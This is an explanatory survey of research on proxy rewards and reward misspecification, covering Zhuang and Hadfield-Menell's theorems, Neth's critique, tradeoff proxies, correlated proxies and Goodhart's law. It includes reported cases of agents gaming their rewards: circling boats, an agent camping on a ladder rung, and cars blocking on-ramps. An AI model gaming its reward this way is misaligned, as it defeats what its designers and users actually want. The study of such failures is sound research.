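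That last step is hard to copy in reinforcement learning. A constant reward gives an agent no reason to do anything in particular, and unlike the contractor, the agent also has to be trained to follow instructions.

The result also depends on care and speed competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider what happens if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. The case for rewarding test scores is then stronger, because the reward encourages both. Where tasks do compete, an employer may be able to separate them, for example by having one teacher cover basic skills and another cover higher-order thinking, so that neither can take time from one to spend on the other.

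Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with patterns in real contracts. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. In fast food, franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. In the model, this is because a restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value and has a reason to protect it, but a manager on commission might run it down. These patterns fit the theory, though they could have other causes.

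### When every feature competes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it harms a person to have a robot maximize an incomplete proxy. They describe the world by a list of numbers s = (s1, ..., sL), one for each feature that the person cares about. (They call features "attributes.") The model has four other ingredients:

- The *utility* U(s) is the person's true reward. It is continuous, and it rises whenever any feature rises.
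- The *constraint* C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are physically possible. C is also continuous and rises with every feature, so we can think of it as a shared budget.
- Each feature i has a *floor* b_i, which is the lowest value it can take.
- The *proxy* depends on J of the features, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them. This makes it a *subset proxy*. (A tradeoff proxy, which includes every feature but balances them wrongly, is the subject of the next section.)

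The robot starts in some state and changes the world gradually, staying within the budget and above the floors. In the long run, it brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest possible value. The model includes no other assumptions about the robot's route.

The results below don't require the utility or the proxy to be linear. The proxy can be a weighted sum with positive weights, a product of powers, or any other continuous formula that rises with each named feature.

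The assumption about C means that every feature uses some of the budget, so the robot can always give up a little of one feature to get a little more of another. A free feature like z can't occur in this model, so no feature drifts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results therefore cover only sacrifice.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles in some state s*, every unmentioned feature is at its floor there. To see why, suppose that an unmentioned feature k is still above its floor. Lower it by a small amount ε. The proxy doesn't change, since it doesn't depend on k, but this frees some of the budget. Spend that on raising a named feature j by a small amount δ. The new state is

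s' = s* − ε·e_k + δ·e_j

where e_k and e_j are steps of one unit in the two features. It is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*, so the robot can't have settled at s*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. The lowest values the omitted features can reach may be tolerable. For example, a car with a weak engine and soft brakes can't jerk its passengers much, even if its reward leaves out comfort.

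### A recommender with four goals

Their main example is a system that decides what to show people on a website. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The utility is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. So the designers use the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality as their proxy.

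If the floors are 0, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. The proxy is highest at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the utility is 14.14.

Now suppose the website starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 90, so a little of the budget is unused. The table follows one route the robot could take, on which the two named features rise together and the two unmentioned ones fall together:

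| State | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot raises utility, by using up the spare budget and then by moving resources to revenue and engagement, which were in short supply. After (5, 5, 5, 5) utility falls, but it doesn't drop below its starting value of 18 until the proxy passes 13.4, about 94% of its maximum. The loss is steepest at the end, where raising the proxy by 1%, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by 1.86 points.

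The initial improvement isn't guaranteed, because a robot could remove diversity before it does anything useful. But every route that settles ends in the state shown in the last row.

Suppose instead that the website starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8. The robot still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and diversity and well-being still fall to 0, but the utility rises by more than 6 points. It rises because the initial state used only 16 of the 100 units in the budget, while the robot uses all 100.

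### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 2 is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result, and it concerns much greater harm. It has a condition: for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The floors play no part in this condition, so the set can include states below them.

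The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if maximizing every subset proxy of the kind described above can drive utility arbitrarily low. More exactly, for any such proxy, any unmentioned feature, and any utility level u, there is some value B such that, if the feature's floor is below B, maximizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or less.

The proof that compactness leads to this harm resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Call a state acceptable if its utility is at least u. Because the set of feasible, acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned feature slightly and raise a named one, provided that the floor is low enough to allow it. This gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state has, so the new state must be unacceptable. A robot that pushes the proxy toward its maximum therefore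 ends up among unacceptable states. (If no feasible state is acceptable to begin with, there is nothing to prove.)

Conversely, when the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a route to its maximum along which the utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

When the true reward and the limit are both linear, the condition always fails, and the harm depends on which feature the designer left out. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 10, both features can go below 0, and the true reward is 2x + y. A person with this reward would always give up a unit of y for a unit of x. If the proxy is x and the floor of y is −100, the robot ends at (110, −100), where the true reward is 120, and lowering the floor would increase it further. But if the proxy is y and the floor of x is −100, the robot ends at (−100, 110), where the true reward is −90, and lowering the floor makes it worse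 without limit.

To say when the condition does hold, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

A feature's sensitivity is the utility the person gains per unit of budget spent on it. By Proposition 1, the set is compact for every u if three conditions hold. Each feature's sensitivity must never rise as the feature increases, and must shrink toward 0. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Raising any feature by one unit must use at least some fixed minimum of the budget.

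Sensitivity can fall because the person values each extra unit less or because each extra unit uses more of the budget. Neither happens in the linear example, where the sensitivities are 2 and 1 everywhere.

In the recommender, the sensitivity of a feature with value s_i is 1/(2s_i), which explains the rise and fall in the table. At (3, 3, 6, 6), a unit of budget is worth about 0.17 points when spent on revenue and 0.08 when spent on diversity, so moving budget from diversity to revenue produces a net gain. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the two are equal. By (7, 7, 1, 1), a unit is worth seven times as much when spent on diversity, but the robot is still moving budget to revenue.

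The recommender doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an example. The theorem requires that raising any feature always uses more of the budget, but the recommender's budget depends on the features' squares, which rise with the features only above 0. A diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3, so the robot gains nothing by going below 0, even if the floor is far lower. The utility ends at 14.14 whatever the floors are. The example still shows how a proxy can help and then harm, but the harm has a limit.

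### Does compactness identify the harmful cases?

The recommender did harm from one starting point and good from another, with the same utility, budget and proxy. Compactness doesn't depend on the starting point, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the compactness condition is too weak in this respect and too strong in another.

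In one example, the true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither feature can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, the robot ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, is worse off, but someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains slightly. The set of possible states is compact, but that doesn't guarantee that the person loses.

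The floor on beauty protects the person who starts at (2, 2). If it were −10 instead of 0, the robot would end at about (4.32, −10). The person would gain another 0.07 units of happiness but lose ten more units of beauty, leaving a utility of about −5.7. Theorem 2 describes what happens when floors are low enough, but it does not show whether they are that low in a particular case.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function that has a minimum. If no state is worth less than 0, then every feasible state is worth at least 0. The set in the condition, with u = 0, is then the whole feasible set without its floors, which extends downward forever. Neth shows how odd this is by replacing x + y with

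σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which squeezes the utility into the range between 0 and 1 but keeps every state in the same order. The robot behaves exactly as before, and the person who started at (3, 3) still ends up in a state they like less. Yet compactness now fails.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns unlimited losses, which are impossible if utility has a minimum, so it is reasonable for the theorem to assume that utility has none. But the conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because a proxy can leave someone much worse off even when the possible losses are limited.

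### Neth's two replacements

By Theorem 1, maximizing a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to that feature's lowest value. Neth starts his argument against maximizing a proxy from this result, then proposes two conditions that give a reason to think the result is bad.

*Minimal Balance* is the condition that, in every feasible state where the true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. When it holds, no state can maximize both the proxy and the true utility, because maximizing the proxy puts every unmentioned feature at its floor. The recommender meets this condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). But a state that falls short of the best can still be better than the starting state, as happened from (2, 2, 2, 2).

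*Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance.

In the recommender example, if diversity is 0, the website can reach a utility of at most 17.32, by setting the other three features to 5.77 each. Actual Balance therefore holds at the state (3, 3, 6, 6), which has a utility of 18, but fails at (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a utility of only 8.

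However, Actual Balance doesn't cover every harmful case. A website that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4) has a utility of 16, which is less than 17.32, so the condition fails for diversity and, by symmetry, for well-being. But the robot still lowers the person's utility to 14.14. The condition compares the start with states in which one particular unmentioned feature is at its floor, whereas under Theorem 1 they all end up there. Comparing the start with the best state in which all the unmentioned features are at their floors would cover this case too.

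Both of Neth's conditions depend on which states are better than others, not on how much better, so squeezing the utility into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't affect them.

Neth thinks Actual Balance is likely to hold because the world is generally "somewhat well-rounded", so completely giving up something important is rarely worth it. He gives the example of an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department's current papers have some significance, and he suggests that if it stopped caring about significance altogether, it would be less successful than it is now, however many papers it published.

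Actual Balance is more plausible for an established department than for a new machine. An untrained self-driving car can hardly drive, so a passenger might prefer almost any trained version. But the passenger might also compare the trained car with driving themselves, which already gives them a fair amount of progress, comfort and safety. Whether Actual Balance holds then depends on whether the starting point is the untrained car or the passenger's own driving.

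Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the difference in true utility between the best state and the one the proxy leads to. In the recommender it is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. Finding and maximizing the true utility is worthwhile only if doing so uses up no more utility than this, so a proxy with a large ideal loss may still be the sensible choice when the true utility is hard to measure. The *actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. It is 3.86 from (3, 3, 6, 6) and −6.14 from (2, 2, 2, 2), where a negative loss is a gain.

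All of these results describe where the robot ends up if it keeps going, but not how fast it gets there. The robot also needs enough control to get there. Neth points out that other influences on the world might keep some features above their minimum values, although he wouldn't count on those influences always being helpful.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to prevent the harm. For both, they keep the compactness condition and assume that the utility function is concave and the constraint function is convex, so extra utility and extra capacity never get easier to obtain.

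One remedy is to have the robot hold every unmentioned feature at its current value. The designer forms the proxy by fixing those features in the true utility function, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. If the website starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), the robot can raise revenue and engagement quality only to 3.74 each, for a utility of 19.5. From (2, 2, 2, 2), it reaches (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2), for a utility of 17.6, compared with 14.14 without the restriction.

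The person can't end up worse off this way, but usually won't reach the best state either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. Updating alone doesn't guarantee any benefit, because a wasteful enough robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person could react. The safest course with such a robot is to turn it off immediately.

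Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*: it changes a feature no more than it has to to achieve its proxy score. They prove that if the proxy names the J features with the highest sensitivities, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the robot stays close enough to the current state. The person has to update the proxy before the robot leaves this region, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

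In the recommender at (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' original proxy is the right one to start with. If the recommender had started at (6, 6, 3, 3), the right proxy would have been diversity and well-being, the two features the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the person names only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state.

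The process can also be quick. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the person could name revenue and diversity, and the robot would set both to 5.24, raising the utility to 19.49. The person would next name engagement quality and well-being, and the robot would set both to 4.74. After these two steps, the utility would be 19.97.

Neth objects that the people who most need these remedies can't use them, because they adopted a proxy when they couldn't measure some of the features. The robot would have to know the values of those features to hold them fixed. To update the proxy, the person would have to be able to name any feature when the update calls for it, and to know every feature's sensitivity, which depends on the true utility. Neth asks why someone who could measure all of that would use a proxy in the first place.

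The objection is convincing for a feature like community well-being, which nobody knows how to measure. It is weaker where the designer can measure each feature but can't include them all at once. For example, a company might afford a thorough survey of its users every few months, but not a score for every item it recommends. It could use the surveys to decide which features to include in the next proxy. The combined remedy needs only two named features at a time, although the robot must still keep the rest from changing between surveys.

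Neth's own suggestion is to use the best available proxy, stop when the true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better one. This is a form of early stopping, which a later section discusses. It requires less of the person, who has to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult, he adds, because a proxy's effects may take time to appear, and when things do get worse, the cause may be something other than the proxy.

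## Does naming every feature that matters solve the problem?

Suppose the recommender's designers find a way to measure diversity and well-being, and put all four features in the reward. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because there is no unmentioned feature for the robot to push to its minimum. But the designers still have to decide how much each feature counts, whether an extra unit always counts the same, and whether they want the feature for its own sake. A mistake about any of these can leave people badly off even when the list is complete.

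### Wrong tradeoffs

Neth mentions a person whose true reward is αx + βy but who has no idea what α and β are, and so uses x + y. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A *tradeoff proxy* rises with every feature that matters, but may trade them off differently than the person would.

Their model builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The true reward U(s) and the proxy V(s) are again continuous and increase with every feature, but neither has to be linear. The set of feasible feature values must be bounded.

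The agent starts with some probability of ending up in each state. As its optimizing power grows, it shifts that probability toward states with a high proxy score, until nearly all of it is close to the maximum. A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if this process always brings the expected true reward down to η or less in the end, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization. (The level η can be anything below the best the person could get, so a "catastrophe" in this sense may be mild.)

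An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to the person (Theorem 6.1).

The first half of the proof shows that the agent always ends up on the frontier, because raising one feature without lowering another would raise the proxy. So if every frontier point is worth more than η, no tradeoff proxy can bring the person down to η. The other half starts with a frontier point s* that is worth η or less. No feasible point is at least as good as s* on every feature and better on one, so it is possible to draw a curved surface that touches the feasible set only at s*. Cross and colleagues construct a V that has this surface as one of its contours and is higher at s* than at any other feasible point.

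In the earlier triangle, where x + y is at most 10, the frontier is the sloping edge. If the true reward is 2x + y, it falls along that edge from 20 at (10, 0) to 10 at (0, 10). A tradeoff proxy therefore leaves the person with at least 10. The proxy x + 2y leaves them with exactly 10, because it is highest at (0, 10).

So a complete list of features guarantees only a point on the frontier, and the worst point there can be very bad. If both features can fall to −100, optimizing the proxy x + 2y leads to (−100, 110), where the true reward is −90. The proxy that left out x led to the same point earlier, and naming x made no difference here because its weight was too small.

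Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its reward rises with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Every point on the curved edge of the feasible set is on the frontier, including the one where the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. The theorem implies that this point is optimal for some reward that rises with satisfaction.

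That reward may not be a weighted sum, because maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point in a dent in the frontier. If the feasible set is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum with no negative weights, a standard result that *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses. One of the weights may have to be zero, as at (10, 0) on the quarter disk. But weights of 0.99 and 0.01 select a point at about (9.9995, 0.1), and the restaurant's customers would hardly notice the difference. In general, positive weights can select points as close as we like to any point on such a frontier. This follows from a result that *On the density of properly maximal claims in financial markets with transaction costs* credits to Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell.

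A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state, but only if the feasible set has an unusual shape. By Corollary 6.1, the set must contain a point such that no other point is at least as high on every feature and none is at least as low on every feature. The triangle has no such point, since (0, 0) is below everything on the edge. A rhombus that slopes down to the right has two, at its top-left and bottom-right tips. Cross and colleagues call such shapes possible but "not terribly natural." They say the same of shapes that make every tradeoff proxy safe. A square is an example, because its top-right corner is best on both features.

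They also point out that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability for each proxy training might produce. They suggest assuming that training favors simple functions, but the answer would then depend heavily on how one measures simplicity. The condition for failure is easier to state for a weighted sum on the triangle. A person whose true reward is 2x + y loses out only if the designer gives y the larger weight.

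### Can people supply the right weights?

The usual way to learn the weights is to ask people to choose between pairs of options, but their answers may not contain the needed information. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who has to say whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or the person's own mother. This person wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect family, and may have no settled view of how to weigh one against the other. If they have to pick, their answer may be arbitrary, but the learning algorithm will still turn it into a weight.

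Flanigan and Si simulated people like this, with known features and one priority for each. When these people resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the learner's assumptions, the learned model was much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. Letting them say they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

Some priorities also can't be judged one case at a time. A person may want the trolley rule not to harm one group disproportionately. Whom to spare in one case then depends on whom the rule spares in all the others, but a question about a single case doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si prove that answers to such questions can give no information about the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the learner knows to look for them. A designer could list every relevant feature of each case and still miss what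 the person cares about, because it is a feature of the whole rule.

### A straight line in place of a curve

Even weights that are right for the present situation can fail if the person's priorities change as the situation does. The person whose true reward is √x + √y is an example. On the triangle, their best point is (5, 5), which is worth 4.47. There, an extra unit of x is worth exactly as much as an extra unit of y, since

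∂U/∂x = 1 / (2√x) and ∂U/∂y = 1 / (2√y)

are both about 0.22. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are therefore nearly right at (5, 5), and anyone who tested them on small changes around that point would find little wrong with them. But the agent doesn't make a small change. It moves along the edge to (10, 0):

| Point | Linear proxy | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| (6, 4) | 5.02 | 4.45 |
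| (7, 3) | 5.04 | 4.38 |
| (8, 2) | 5.06 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 5.08 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 5.10 | 3.16 |

The person loses 29% of their true reward for a 2% gain in the proxy. Nearly two thirds of the loss comes from giving up the last unit of y. By then, y is scarce and the person values it highly, but its weight in the proxy is still 0.49.

Estimating the weights at a different point doesn't help. At (8, 2), this person would trade two units of x for one of y, so choices near that point would suggest weights of about 0.33 and 0.67. The person wanted somewhat more y, but an agent maximizing the linear reward with these weights would give up all of x and go to (0, 10), which is also worth 3.16.

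As with subset proxies, the harm depends on the starting point. A final value of 3.16 is a gain from (1, 1), which is worth 2, but a loss from (3, 3), which is worth 3.46.

A designer who knew the shape of the curve could use √x and √y as the features. The true reward would then be a plain sum, and the limit x + y ≤ 10 would become a quarter disk in the new features. With the same slightly wrong weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent would choose x = 5.2 and y = 4.8, for a true reward of 4.471, close to the best possible 4.472. So a list of features is complete only if it includes the right form of each one, such as √x instead of x.

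### Means and ends

Many features matter mainly because of what they lead to. A passenger wants speed to arrive, and wants the car in the center of its lane so that it doesn't hit anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for a means can stop an agent from ever reaching the end that the means serves.

Their example has three states:

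- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. The agent can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε.
- Leaving takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. It then always returns to the common state.

The person wants the agent to keep going around this loop. If ε is 1/100 and M is 1,000, a loop takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The agent earns 1,000 − 1 = 999 points per loop, or about 9.8 per step.

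Now suppose that the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to M/20, which is 50. The agent's two main options are:

| | Keep looping | Stay at the instrumental goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward per step | 9.8 | −1 |
| Proxy reward per step | 10.3 | 50 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, and the person gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible. A visit to the terminal goal still earns 20 times as much as a step at the instrumental goal, but the agent can make only one visit every 102 steps.

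A much smaller bonus would have had the same effect. With no reward in the common state, the agent prefers to stay at the instrumental goal whenever the proxy reward there is more than

εM / (1 + ε)

which is 9.9 in this case, or about 1% of the reward at the terminal goal. The bonus is dangerous because the terminal goal is so hard to revisit. If ε were 1/10, a loop would take only 12 steps, the threshold would be about 91, and a bonus of 50 would do no harm.

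We can also see this geometrically, by treating the share of time spent in each state as a feature. The true weights are 0, −1 and M, and the feasible shares form a triangle with a corner for each of three policies: staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and looping. The triangle is very flat, because the agent can spend at most 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal. A slight change in the direction of the weights is therefore enough to move the best point to another corner. The reward names every state, and only one weight is wrong. (This is not a tradeoff proxy in Cross and colleagues' sense, because the person would rather spend less time at the instrumental goal, not more.)

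Marklund and colleagues' general result concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, meaning the rewards the agent can expect from that state onward, relative to the average. They consider proxies equivalent to

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0. However small β is, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Preference learning can produce such a proxy by itself. People may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising place, but the Bradley–Terry formula counts only the rewards inside the clip, so the learned reward also includes the promise of later reward. In Marklund and colleagues' model, if the clips are single steps and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. In the three-state example with a small ε, the agent then gets stuck for any M slightly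 above 1. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

Similar things have happened in games and simulations. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 agent that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and its learned reward gave it points for getting close. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles to hit the same targets again. A simulated cyclist that earned points for moving toward its destination rode in circles around it.

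The cyclist's designers could have subtracted as many points for moving away as they gave for moving closer, so that a full circle earned nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the general form of this correction, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the three-state example, the agent would receive 50 points when it reached the instrumental goal and lose them when it left, so it would gain nothing by staying.

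Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a less rewarding state along the way is easy to stay in. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### When is a linear proxy harmless?

The clearest case is a true reward that is itself linear, with nearly the same weights. Write w for the true weights, v for the proxy's, p for the person's best feasible point and q for the point the agent chooses. The person's loss is

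w·p − w·q = (w − v)·(p − q) + (v·p − v·q)

The last bracket can't be positive, because q has the highest proxy score. So

loss ≤ ‖w − v‖ × ‖p − q‖

and a small error in the weights causes at most a small loss, unless the two points are very far apart. In the earlier case where the true weights were the proxy's 0.51 and 0.49 reversed, the bound is 0.4, twice the actual loss of 0.2. The bound doesn't protect the person with √x + √y, because no single set of weights describes what they want.

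Linearity is important here. Cross and colleagues also consider continuous value functions of any shape, and prove that a proxy can match the true function as closely as we like on almost all states and still be highest at the state the person values least. The proxy only needs a narrow spike at that state. In a simpler example, an agent sets two railroad switches. Its values match the human ones for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A weighted sum of fixed features can't have such a spike, so this can't happen when the proxy and the true reward are both linear.

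A linear proxy is also harmless if it selects the same corner as the true reward, even if its weights are far off. On the triangle, a proxy with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 selects the best point for someone whose true weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The proxy doesn't have to name every feature, as we saw when maximizing x alone also maximized 2x + y. But the designer usually can't tell in advance whether the corners coincide, and a change in the feasible set can make them differ.

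Karwowski and colleagues show that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when their *projected angle* is zero. This is the angle between the rewards after removing the part of each that no policy can affect. For example, suppose the agent always uses its full ten units of effort, so that x + y = 10. Then 2x + y equals 10 + x, and 101x + 100y equals 1,000 + x, so both rewards rank policies by x alone despite their very different weights. Weights of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are almost the same, but they rank the points on the edge x + y = 10 in opposite orders.

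Most pairs of rewards fall between these extremes. Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, each with a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. They then had agents optimize each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. In the rest it didn't, but the agent may still not have reached the best policy. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a human designer's proxy would fail.

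### Proxies that are right on average

A designer seldom knows the true weights, but may know that the proxy has risen and fallen with the true reward so far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. The *base policy* represents ordinary behavior, such as the way people normally drive. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above 0, across the states and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent that optimizes such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

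The definition doesn't require the proxy to name the right features or weight them correctly. It also doesn't require the agent to achieve the best possible outcome, since a mediocre agent that beats the base policy isn't hacking.

For a linear proxy, the correlation depends on how the features vary together. Suppose that x and y vary equally and have a correlation of ρ under the base policy. The correlation between 2x + y and x + 2y is then

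(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

If x and y tend to rise together, with ρ = 0.9, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.99, and the wrong weights look almost perfect. If x and y are uncorrelated, the correlation between the rewards is 0.8. But an optimizing agent goes to the sloping edge of the triangle, where each extra unit of x replaces a unit of y, so ρ is −1 and the correlation between the rewards is also −1.

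One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But the agent learned to raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

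Their remedy is to penalize the agent for departing from the base policy. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the agent's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is 0 if they are the same, and grows quickly if the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the guarantee falls to −0.25, so the person may be worse off. The formula doesn't apply if the agent does anything that the base policy never does.

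The penalty worked well in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

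Agents that optimized the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy in every case, while the penalized agents beat the base policy. But these results use the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to find that strength some other way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method's worst-case guarantee is weak. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. Their bound on the true gain is higher, at 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the example with a χ² of 1. In their experiments, the resulting agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

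They also offer a version for true rewards that are linear in known features. It searches for the worst weights consistent with the correlation, so a designer can see which features the agent is most likely to sacrifice. This version suits a designer who has named the right features but doesn't trust the weights. If the true reward were √x + √y, the list of features would have to include √x and √y.

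## Why does a reward that fits ordinary behavior fail under strong optimization?

In the traffic simulation where self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, average speed was a good guide to commute times until an agent began to maximize it. People often explain such failures by *Goodhart's law*, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

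A measure can fail in more than one way. Scott Garrabrant proposed a list of four, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define more carefully:

- *Regressional Goodhart*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks lucky noise.
- *Extremal Goodhart*: selecting for a high proxy score leads to situations unlike the ones in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal.
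- *Causal Goodhart*: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher improves students' grades by altering the grades.
- *Adversarial Goodhart*: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly untrue) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A single failure can be of several of these kinds. Blocking the on-ramps is an extremal failure because ordinary traffic contains no such blockades, and also a causal one because it raises average speed without shortening anyone's commute.

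Extremal Goodhart is the kind that matters most for linear rewards. A linear reward can fit ordinary behavior well because almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough range. For example, the weights for the person with √x + √y fit only near (5, 5). An agent that maximizes the reward usually leaves the range where it fits, so the reward may no longer match what the person wants.

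### What is speed worth?

Suppose that a passenger's true reward for driving at v meters per second is

v − v²/60

The value rises to 15 at a speed of 30 m/s. Beyond that, the extra danger and noise outweigh the time saved, and the value falls to 0 at 60 m/s.

The designer doesn't know this formula and has only seen ordinary driving, at 10 to 20 m/s. They draw a straight line through the values at 10 and 20 m/s, which gives 3.33 + 0.5v.

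| Speed (m/s) | Value according to the line | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
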